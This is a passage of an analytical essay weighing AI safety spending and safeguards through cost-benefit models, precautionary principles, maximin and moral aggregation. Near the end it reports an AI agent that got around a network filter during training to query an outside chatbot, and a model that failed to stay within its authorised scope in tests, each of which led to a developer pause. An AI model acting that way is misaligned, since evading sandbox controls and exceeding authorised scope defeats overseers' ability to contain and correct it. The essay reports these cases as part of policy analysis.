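For a fuller estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without spending and arrives after ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. He then changes one assumption at a time.

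| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| VSL of $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to the living also count | 29.5% |

Every figure except the last covers only people alive today. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue that concern for people alive today is enough to justify large spending on preventing catastrophes. In the last row, Jones values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average person alive today, since a newborn has more years ahead than a 40-year-old.

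Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mainly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The January version called spending at least 1% of GDP optimal in most scenarios, but in the version published later in 2025 as a book chapter, Jones writes only that it "can be justified". Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still reports an average slightly above 8% and zero spending in about a third of cases.

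However, the January figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's own assumptions. A year's GDP is $85,000 per person. In the baseline, spending that much halves the removable risk from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The first dollars reduce risk more than later ones, but even they return only about 40 cents each, so the best amount to spend would be nothing.

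The discrepancy seems to come from the units of time. According to Jones, spending is worthwhile when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1,

where *ξ* is the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is what removing that risk would be worth, in years of GDP. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. But *W* is a multiple of one year's GDP, while the spending goes on for ten years and costs ten times as much as a single year of it. If we count all ten years of costs, *T* cancels out and the product is 0.3.

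This correction weakens Jones's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending for the sake of living people becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk, with future people counted as in the table, it gives about 5% of GDP. The case for spending a large share of GDP therefore depends more on a high estimate of the risk, or on concern for future people, than Jones suggests.

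### How much risk to accept for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had earlier asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. Suppose AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. If *U*₀ is total expected well-being without the AI and *U*₁ is total well-being with it, provided humanity survives, then the largest acceptable risk is

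*δ** = 1 − *U*₀ / *U*₁.

The answer depends mostly on *γ*, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists also call risk aversion.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 1 or less, well-being rises without limit as people get richer, so enough growth can compensate for almost any risk. When *γ* is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, and people already have much of what consumption can give them, so even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount. Jones (2025) gives the example, in a set of slides, of a fourth flat-screen TV, which nobody needs. People would accept more risk in exchange for longer lives. If AI also halved the death rate, for instance by curing cancer, people with a *γ* of 2 or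 3 would accept a risk of more than a quarter, because they would be trading one chance of dying for another.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for AI that could do all economically valuable work better than humans. In their baseline, a benevolent planner chooses between growth of 1.75% a year without the AI and 30% with it. The baseline planner discounts the future at 3% a year, has risk aversion of 1.5, and accepts the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% if risk aversion is 1, and about 0.001% if it is 2.

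The gap between 0.28% and Jones's results is surprising, because the planner in this baseline is less risk-averse and is offered much faster growth than the people in Jones's second row, who would accept 4.9%. Neither Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% nor Jones's 4.9% includes any reduction in the death rate, so that omission doesn't explain the gap.

Most of the gap comes from the value of being alive. Jones sets it to match the VSL, so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, or about $250,000 in the United States. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, well-being is

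*u*(*C*) = 2 × (1 − 1/√*C*),

which is zero, the same as death, when consumption *C* is 1. They describe this level as subsistence. Working backwards from their results, we find that they set today's consumption at about 47,000. At that level people already have 99.5% of the well-being that any amount of consumption could bring, so even unlimited wealth could not justify a risk much above 0.5%. The formula also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption.

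If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, discount rate and risk aversion but value a year of life as Jones does, the planner accepts a risk of up to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much risk people should accept. The 16% limit is also unreliable, since it falls to about 10% with Jones's growth and discount rates. Growiec and Prettner add that the real decision may be made by a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

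### What if nobody knows whether the spending works?

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what their planner would pay to avoid extinction. Even with a risk aversion of 1, which they consider conservative, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But an attempt to reduce the risk is worth less than its certain removal, just as someone who would pay $100,000 for a cure should pay less for a treatment that probably won't work.

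There is little evidence on how well safety spending reduces the risk of extinction, and Jones's values for its effectiveness are assumptions. The economist Gans objects that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically. In that case, most of the cost would be lost growth and delayed medicines rather than research spending.

We can partly answer this objection by asking how effective a measure would have to be, as we did with the 25 lives for the example safeguard. One tenth of one percent of US GDP is about $31 billion, or $86 per person. At a VSL of $10 million, spending that amount once is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.00086 percentage points. If slowing AI for a year cost each person $850 in lost income, the slowdown would have to lower the risk by at least 0.0085 percentage points, and by more if it also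 delayed cures.

This calculation gives a threshold, which experts may find easier to discuss than the unknown it replaces. It also shows why spending the first $31 billion should be a separate decision from spending the next $3 trillion. In Jones's model, each dollar achieves only slightly less than the one before. If companies have neglected cheap and effective measures, as the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris believes, the first few billion dollars could achieve far more than in the model, and later spending far less.

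Gans also reports a challenge to the VSL from the economist Judy Chevalier, who inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from what society spends on protection from asteroids. At that value, the example safeguard would provide only $37.5 million of protection a year and would fail the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. Optimal spending in Jones's baseline would also fall to zero, even without the correction for time. However, asteroid budgets reflect what governments choose to spend, which may be less than people would pay. Protection from asteroids is a global public good, so we should expect governments to provide too little of it.

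### From small risks to extinction

Economists usually estimate the VSL from small risks, for example by comparing the wages of safer and more dangerous jobs. The example safeguard lowers each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 6 million, so a value based on small risks is reasonable there, but applying it to extinction is more doubtful.

Multiplying a large risk by the usual value of a statistical life (VSL) can overstate what people would pay to avoid it, because they cannot pay more than they have. At a VSL of $10 million, someone would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, but she would have to pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, and most people don't have $1 million. The amount people can pay per unit of risk must therefore fall as the risk grows. They might still demand far more than the usual calculation gives to accept a large risk.

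Extinction may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify a stricter limit on risk. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary explanation for this intuition. A person who risks her own life may leave children behind, but nobody's children survive an extinction, so natural selection should have made us more averse to risks that everyone shares.

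These problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, so we can't treat a figure based on the VSL as a minimum. The first problem matters more when the risk is large. If a safeguard lowers the yearly risk of extinction by only one in ten million, as in one version of the example, people could easily afford the $1.00 each that the VSL implies, and the estimate is more likely to undervalue the reduction than to overvalue it.

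### Deaths caused by the cost itself

Some critics of regulation argue that its costs can kill people. *Important question*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, criticises draft US rules that would have required federal agencies to assess the impact of AI systems they use. It argues that if rules make people poorer, they have less to spend on healthier living or home security, and some of them die sooner. The essay estimates one such death for roughly every $75 million of cost, though it notes that other estimates vary.

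On that estimate, the example filter's $250 million cost causes three to four deaths a year, and the filter still saves about 47 lives overall. A filter that saved ten lives at the same cost would also prevent more deaths than it caused, but it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because its protection would be worth only $100 million. With a VSL of $10 million, every measure that passes the ordinary test costs less than $10 million per life saved, well below the $75 million limit. The argument from lost income therefore adds little for anyone who already does a full cost-benefit analysis. It is more useful as a reply to someone who refuses to put a price on life, because it shows that a sufficiently expensive rule can itself cause deaths.

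The Competitive Enterprise Institute adds that these deaths grow over time because money spent on compliance cannot be invested. In its example, a $1 billion rule saves 50 lives once. Of that $1 billion, $750 million would otherwise have been invested at 7% a year, while the cost that leads to one death rises by 2% a year. The Institute concludes that the rule causes more deaths than it prevents after about ten years. Simply compounding its figures, however, gives more than thirty years.

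An analyst who includes the growth of lost investments should also include what the survivors would earn and invest. An attack would destroy investments too, so preventing it has a similar long-term benefit. Lost investment is still a valid cost of the rule, and so are any deaths from delayed medical advances.

### Public goods and deep uncertainty

Ziosi and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and that it does not account well for effects on public goods or for harms that nobody can quantify. Some AI companies' safety frameworks refer to weighing benefits against risks, but Ziosi and colleagues consider the usual methods for such decisions largely untested for the most advanced AI.

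The complaint about public goods is partly right, because it can be hard to find out what the protection is worth to each person, but Samuelson's condition is itself a cost-benefit rule. A developer that counted only its own customers would wrongly reject the example safeguard, but any other method of weighing options would give the same wrong answer if it left out the same people.

Uncertainty about the chance of an attack is a harder problem. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance without the filter at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the filter's benefit is $50 million, $500 million or $5 billion. The average is $1.85 billion, but 90% of that comes from the highest estimate. Reporting only the average would make the filter look clearly worth its cost, even though the lowest estimate puts its benefit below its cost.

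The analyst can instead report that the filter breaks even at a 0.05% chance of an attack. The experts then need to argue only about whether the chance is above or below that figure. The second and third can stop arguing about whether it is 0.1% or 1%, because they would recommend the filter either way. They still disagree with the first expert, and if none of them can give good grounds for a number, the calculation cannot settle whether to use the filter.

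Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, an alternative that planners use for climate and disaster risks. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success, and look for one that does reasonably well in most of those futures. A developer might compare the example safeguard with a lighter filter that it could quickly strengthen, and find that the lighter filter loses less if attacks are rare and still provides some protection if they are common. The method doesn't require agreed probabilities, but someone still has to choose which futures to test and decide what counts as doing reasonably well.

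Some harms, such as discrimination or a loss of trust in public institutions, are very hard to estimate in dollars. Leaving them out of the total is the same as valuing them at zero. An analyst can list them beside the total and ask how large they would have to be to change the result. The example safeguard has a net benefit of $250 million a year, so its unmeasured harms would have to exceed $2.50 per user a year to outweigh it. If the filter mainly blocked harmless questions from people writing in a minority language, some critics would say that a dollar figure cannot settle whether that is fair.

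Jones estimates what society should spend or risk in general, as do Growiec and Prettner, but neither work evaluates a particular safety rule. A regulator deciding whether to require a misuse filter would need separate estimates for that filter, and would still have to rely on judgement about the chance of an attack.

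## Precautionary tests

If nobody can justify a number, a developer might decide by precaution instead of calculation. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that it is real. Supporters often argue from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

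### Four versions of the principle

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one bad argument against the example safeguard, that the developer should wait for proof that an attack is coming, but there may still be good arguments against it, such as its cost. Critics therefore call this version trivial. It still has some force, because an analyst who left every unproven harm out of the total would violate it.

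About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference agreed on a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The developer in the example would have to show that its model is safe before releasing it. On a strict reading, it could not release the model even with the filter, because an attack would still be possible.

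A third version borrows a rule from decision theory called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the burden-of-proof version but defends special precautions against catastrophic worst-case scenarios. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay because precautions cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. The first two are reasons to do a cost-benefit analysis properly, and only the third calls for a different rule.

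Sunstein (2006) treats irreversible harm separately in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. When regulators know little about such a harm, he recommends that they buy an "option", paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. This advice applies to open-weight models, which a developer can't take back after release. Suppose releasing a model is worth $300 million if it is safe and does $2 billion of harm if it is dangerous. Waiting a year for better tests costs $100 million of the benefit but lets the developer withhold a dangerous model. Waiting is then better if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%.

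### A range without odds

Economists since Frank Knight in 1921 have distinguished risk, where we can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where we can't. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) adds an intermediate case, "bounded" uncertainty, where we know only that the probability lies within some range.

Suppose experts agree only that the yearly chance of an attack without the example filter is between 0.002% and 1%. The filter still halves that chance and still costs $250 million. At the low end it saves one life a year, worth $10 million, and at the high end it saves 500, worth $5 billion.

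A range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, so regulators should adopt it even if the lowest estimate is right. But for the example safeguard, the estimated range for the chance of an attack includes the break-even point of 0.05%, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on which estimate is used.

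One response is to treat every value in the range as equally likely. The average chance of an attack is then about 0.5%, and the filter is worth about $2.5 billion a year. But we could just as well treat every factor of ten as equally likely, which gives more weight to small values and lowers the average to about 0.16% and the benefit to about $800 million. The filter passes on both assumptions, but if it cost $1 billion it would pass only on the first. Sunstein considers it arbitrary to assume equal probabilities, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

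Maximin avoids the need to choose an average. The table adds expected deaths, at $10 million each, to the cost of the filter.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Loss without the filter | Loss with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | $20 million | $260 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $5.25 billion |

The worst case is $10 billion without the filter and $5.25 billion with it, so the filter is the maximin choice. The low estimate doesn't affect this result, no matter how many experts believe it.

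Some theorists prefer a rule called minimax regret, which gives some weight to forgone benefits. Under this rule, we choose the option that minimizes the most we could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. We would again adopt the example safeguard, because it could waste $240 million, but leaving it out could make us $4.75 billion worse off. The two rules give different results for a filter that costs $4 billion. Under maximin, we would adopt it because a worst-case loss of $9 billion is better than one of $10 billion, but under minimax regret we would reject it because it could waste $3.99 billion, while leaving it out could make us at most $1 billion worse off.

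The result also depends on what we count as an outcome. The table averages over attacks within each row. If the possible outcomes are instead "attack" and "no attack", the worst case is 100,000 deaths with or without the filter, but with the filter users also lose $250 million. Maximin then rejects the filter, as it would any costly safeguard that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out or making it less severe.

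The right reading depends on why we care about worst cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons. One is ambiguity aversion, which says that people who lack precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which says that worse scenarios deserve more attention in themselves. Ambiguity aversion supports the calculation in the table, and it is the more natural reason when a safeguard only changes the odds.

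### When it makes sense to plan for the worst

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, a regulator would ban it to avoid the small loss.

Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice but thought it suitable only in special circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on that idea. He asks us to choose between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If we have no idea of the odds, the second is clearly more sensible. Gardiner would apply maximin only when four conditions hold.

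| Gardiner's condition | Example safeguard | Permanent ban on more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Mostly met: the estimates differ 500-fold | Met |
| We care little about what we give up | Met for most users, who lose $2.50 a year | Not met |
| The rejected option has an unacceptable outcome | Met, but the filter has one too | Met, if AI could cause extinction |
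| The threat is realistic | Met, by assumption | Disputed |

The ban fails the second condition because, as Sunstein points out, giving up AI to avoid its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. Gardiner thought that action on climate change met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost. Sunstein doubts that even climate action meets it, since higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment.

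The example safeguard comes closer, but it does not clearly meet the third condition. Gardiner assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, like the slap on the wrist. The filter does not guarantee one, because an attack can still happen. A measure that limited the damage, such as a stockpile of vaccines, would fit his account better.

Sunstein also considers whether the second condition makes the principle trivial. If people could remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1 each, they should clearly pay, and they would hardly need a principle to reach that conclusion. Precaution is expensive in the harder cases, so they don't meet the condition.

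Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this assumes people can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Economists such as Milton Friedman thought that we could always treat people as if they did, since their choices reveal what they believe. But we could infer probabilities in the same way from how Sunstein's two Labradors react to cars and strangers, and nobody would base a regulation on those. Sunstein's reply is weaker under bounded uncertainty, where we know the range a probability falls in. If we knew that the chance of a disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05%, refusing to accept any such risk would look like extreme risk aversion.

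Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we lose by avoiding it. We can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. In the example, the worst estimates differ by $4.75 billion and the most we can waste on the filter is $240 million, so the filter looks like a good choice. This test is closer to a crude cost-benefit analysis than to maximin, and it seems more sensible for most safeguards.

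### When precaution forbids every option

Suppose the filter also blocks research on a vaccine that might prevent a pandemic. Under the burden-of-proof version, the developer may not release the model without the filter, because it can't prove that the model wouldn't help an attacker. It may not release the model with the filter either, because it can't prove that the lost research wouldn't lead to deaths. Withholding the model would stop the research too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the strong version paralysing because every step, including inaction, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden.

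Defenders reply that he is attacking an exaggerated version of the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most formulations cover only severe threats, and the possible harms of regulating and not regulating are rarely equal. This is a good answer when a precaution's side effects are minor, but in the vaccine case both threats are severe.

A second reply is that precautions should be proportionate. The philosopher David Resnik would require only reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and his criteria for a reasonable measure include effectiveness, proportionality and cost-effectiveness. A developer following him would probably keep the filter and give vetted vaccine researchers a less restricted model. If a narrower filter stopped just as many attacks without blocking the vaccine research, cost-effectiveness alone would be enough to choose it.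 But the developer can use cost-effectiveness only to find the measure that sacrifices least for a given level of protection, not to decide how much vaccine research to give up for more protection.

The developer can also compare the worst cases of both options. Suppose the pandemic would kill one million people, and blocking the research raises the pandemic's yearly probability by between zero and 0.1 percentage points. Ignoring money, the worst case without the filter is 1,000 expected deaths a year from attacks. With the filter, it is 500 from attacks and 1,000 from the pandemic, so a developer using maximin would now reject the filter. If access for vetted researchers preserved nine tenths of the research without helping attackers, the worst case with the filter would fall to 600 deaths, and the developer would adopt it again.

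This breaks the deadlock, but it gives enormous influence to whoever offers the highest estimate. For almost any precaution, someone can tell a story in which it leads to a catastrophe. Hopster, who defends precaution for climate decisions that cost-benefit analysis can't settle, observes that scholars on all sides seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. They still need a way to decide which threats qualify. Resnik looks for scientific arguments, such as precedents or analogies, and holds that a threat can be plausible even if it is very improbable. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. Precaution therefore requires less from experts than a full cost-benefit analysis, but they still have to say which dangers are too unlikely to count.

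### Is precaution already a legal duty?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to act on the risk of human extinction from AI, including by regulating developers. They say precaution has spread from environmental treaties to public health and biotechnology, and is now a general principle of international law. In their view, enough experts fear extinction for it to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage, even though scientists disagree about it. They also rely on states' duty under human rights law to protect the right to life, including from private companies.

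The first step is the most contested. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards recognising it, and held that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on plausible signs of risk. Druzin and colleagues would also keep AI products off the market until their developers fully understand the possible harms, though they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. Taken literally, their proposal would keep the example model off the market with or without its filter.

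The legal scholar John McGinnis argues the opposite in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), which Druzin and colleagues quote. He says that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that it threatens our existence. Because regulation would hinder those benefits, he thinks it should wait until regulators know more. He is right that AI may save lives as well as endanger them, but waiting is sensible only if regulators can still act once they know more. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when the evidence is poorest, and may achieve little by the time governments understand the danger.

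Both sides cite Sunstein in support. McGinnis cites his criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein accepts, in the same book, a large margin of safety against catastrophes of unknown probability, as long as regulators choose the least costly means. However, that condition does not settle how much safety they should seek, and Sunstein's later warning about the gains from AI suggests that he would not seek it regardless of cost.

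*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It recommends that policymakers use predictions and simulations as well as observed harms, in the spirit of the Rio Declaration. But it also recommends that they balance the benefits of AI against its material risks, which a strict burden of proof would not allow.

### Could a safeguard make the disaster worse?

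Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that precautions against AI may themselves be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. If we give her chalk, she climbs higher, and a fall that would have broken a few bones kills her instead.

Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
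2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. If we add safeguards, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not add safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which we must decide which premise to reject, and they don't extend it to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

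The argument doesn't apply to the example safeguard as described, because we are comparing the same model with and without the filter. But the filter could make the developer confident enough to release a more powerful model. If the yearly chance of an attack was 0.1% with the old model and no filter, and is 0.15% with the new model and a filter, the filter has indirectly made an attack more likely. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI relied on strict safeguards when it released GPT-6 Astra broadly.

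The first premise is doubtful. A constant yearly risk, however small, makes failure almost certain eventually, but the risk may fall. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain, and a safeguard that makes failures deadlier can still save lives if it makes them less likely. If it cut the chance of a failure from 100% to 50% and raised the death toll of a failure from 10,000 to 15,000, expected deaths would fall from 10,000 to 7,500.

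The second premise puts too much weight on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times deadlier, but of course we should still save it. They reply that the real situation is less simple, because a small disaster might prompt measures that prevent a larger one. That is possible, but the case against safeguards then depends on how people would respond to a small disaster, which the four premises leave out.

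The premise also leaves out the benefits of AI before it fails. Suppose a safeguard postpones a failure by five years and raises its death toll from 10,000 to 100,000. If AI saves 20,000 lives a year through better medicine in the meantime, the delay saves 100,000 lives and leads to 90,000 more deaths from the failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider such benefits too speculative to rely on, since a powerful AI could also create a new disease. But their estimate of how much worse a later failure would be is no less speculative.

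The third premise is plausible for safeguards that make it easier to continue AI development, for example by attracting investment to AI that seems safe. It is much less plausible for safeguards that limit capabilities, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or pausing its training. The argument therefore counts against some safeguards at most, and it may support pauses.

### Thresholds and pauses in practice

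Leading developers mostly apply precaution through capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer commits to certain steps if a model reaches it. This lets the developer act on what the model can do without estimating how likely anyone is to use it for an attack.

Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers treat these thresholds as tripwires that stop a release or further development, while others treat them as a ladder on which each step brings stricter safeguards. Stopping a release deprives every would-be user of the model, whereas stricter safeguards mostly burden the users whose requests they block.

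Developers also often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The margin should allow for tests that underestimate a model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. It can determine whether a developer adds a safeguard. Given the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, a developer that acted on the central estimate would leave out the example safeguard, while one that allowed for the upper end of the range would add it.

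A few developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This approach is milder than the burden-of-proof version, because the developer only has to show that the risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and so may create a false sense of safety.

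Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The burden of a pause would have fallen mainly on Anthropic's shareholders and customers, whereas third parties bear any extra risk from continuing.

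The condition about competitors implies a cost-benefit test, since a pause protects hardly anyone if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. A follower of maximin could reach the same conclusion by arguing that the worst case is a less careful company in the lead. But every developer can say this about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A developer that kept the old pledge alone would have given up a lot, but the pledge gave competitors some assurance that they would not be the only ones to stop.

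In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This closely follows the Rio version, because the company acted before it was certain. Later that month, after the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

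A broader pause followed in September. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that had got around a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The pause immediately delayed the company's research, and future users would have to wait longer for better models.

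OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the revenue from a new model, and customers went without it but kept the existing version of Astra. The decision relied less on precaution than the August pause did, because OpenAI had observed the fault rather than only suspected it. A cost-benefit analyst could have made the same decision if the expected harm from a model that exceeds its instructions was greater than the value of releasing it on time.

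In each case, the company that stood to lose from a pause also decided whether one was necessary and when it could end. By contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

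## Effects that are tiny for each person and fall on many

Nobody in the example gains or loses much from the filter, except the people whom an attack would kill. Each user loses $2.50 a year, and each inhabitant's yearly risk of death falls by one in six million, which is worth $1.67. These amounts look important only when multiplied by hundreds of millions of people. Some philosophers reject such multiplication, at least when one person has far more at stake than anyone else.

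### The harmless torturers

In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that we should count even effects that nobody can notice. McMahan (2021) restates Parfit's best-known case in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*. A thousand torturers each have a button that gives each of a thousand victims an electric shock too weak to feel. When they all press their buttons at once, each victim suffers eight hours of agony. Any one torturer could point out that no victim would have noticed if he had not pressed his button.

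Parfit concluded that each torturer acts as wrongly as one who gives all thousand shocks to a single victim. He offered two explanations. The first is that each torturer adds a tiny amount to the suffering of a thousand people, which adds up to a large total. The second, for readers who doubt that pain can get worse without anyone feeling it, is that an act is wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause great harm.

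Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that Parfit takes pain as the standard example of harm and assumes that "at least as bad as" is transitive. Parfit needs transitivity to argue that, since a thousand steps end in agony, some of them must make the pain worse even though nobody can feel the difference. Neither objection matters much for the filter, because its benefit is a small cut in each person's risk of death rather than an imperceptible change in pain. The filter doesn't change what happens to nearly everyone, but it saves a few people's lives.

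McMahan agrees that the torturers act very wrongly but doubts that the total suffering each one causes explains why. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a thousand victims. No victim is shocked twice, so a million people each feel a slight annoyance. This seems less wrong than what the torturers do, even if each person shocked five thousand victims instead. McMahan concludes that the wrongness of an act also depends on how much harm the individual victim suffers from all the acts together.

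The filter's costs resemble these scattered shocks, because each of 100 million users loses $2.50 and nobody loses more. Ten developers who each add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack are more like the torturers, because they all add to the same people's risk of death. McMahan also thinks it makes no difference whether the rest of the harm comes from other people or from nature. If he is right, a developer whose model makes an epidemic slightly more likely can't excuse itself by saying that most of the risk is natural, though unlike the torturers it doesn't intend the harm.

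Parfit also considered everyday choices, such as whether to drive or take the bus. A commuter who drives saves himself some time but might delay a thousand others by two seconds each, or 33 minutes in total. If all commuters ignore two-second delays, everyone spends much longer travelling. Parfit thought common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does serious harm leaves somebody with an obvious complaint. But a developer with 100 million users can do serious harm in total without giving any one person much to complain about.

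He also set a limit on the duty to contribute. If enough people have already given water to fill a cart for wounded men, another pint helps nobody. Likewise, a filter is not worth adding if it stops only attacks that other safeguards would have stopped.

### One person's agony and many small pleasures

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) uses a famous example to argue against simply adding up harms across people. Equipment has fallen on a man's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left. If they wait until it ends, his injury will not get worse, but he will stay in agony. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

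According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), contractualists like Scanlon judge an act by whether it follows a principle that no single person could reasonably reject on their own behalf. Each viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of football, while the trapped man can complain about an hour of agony. Nobody can complain on behalf of all the viewers together, because nobody experiences the sum of their disappointments.

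By this reasoning, if a filter saved one known person's life each year, users could not object to losing $2.50 each, even if there were billions of them. A cost-benefit analyst would disagree, because even 100 million users would together lose $250 million to save one life.

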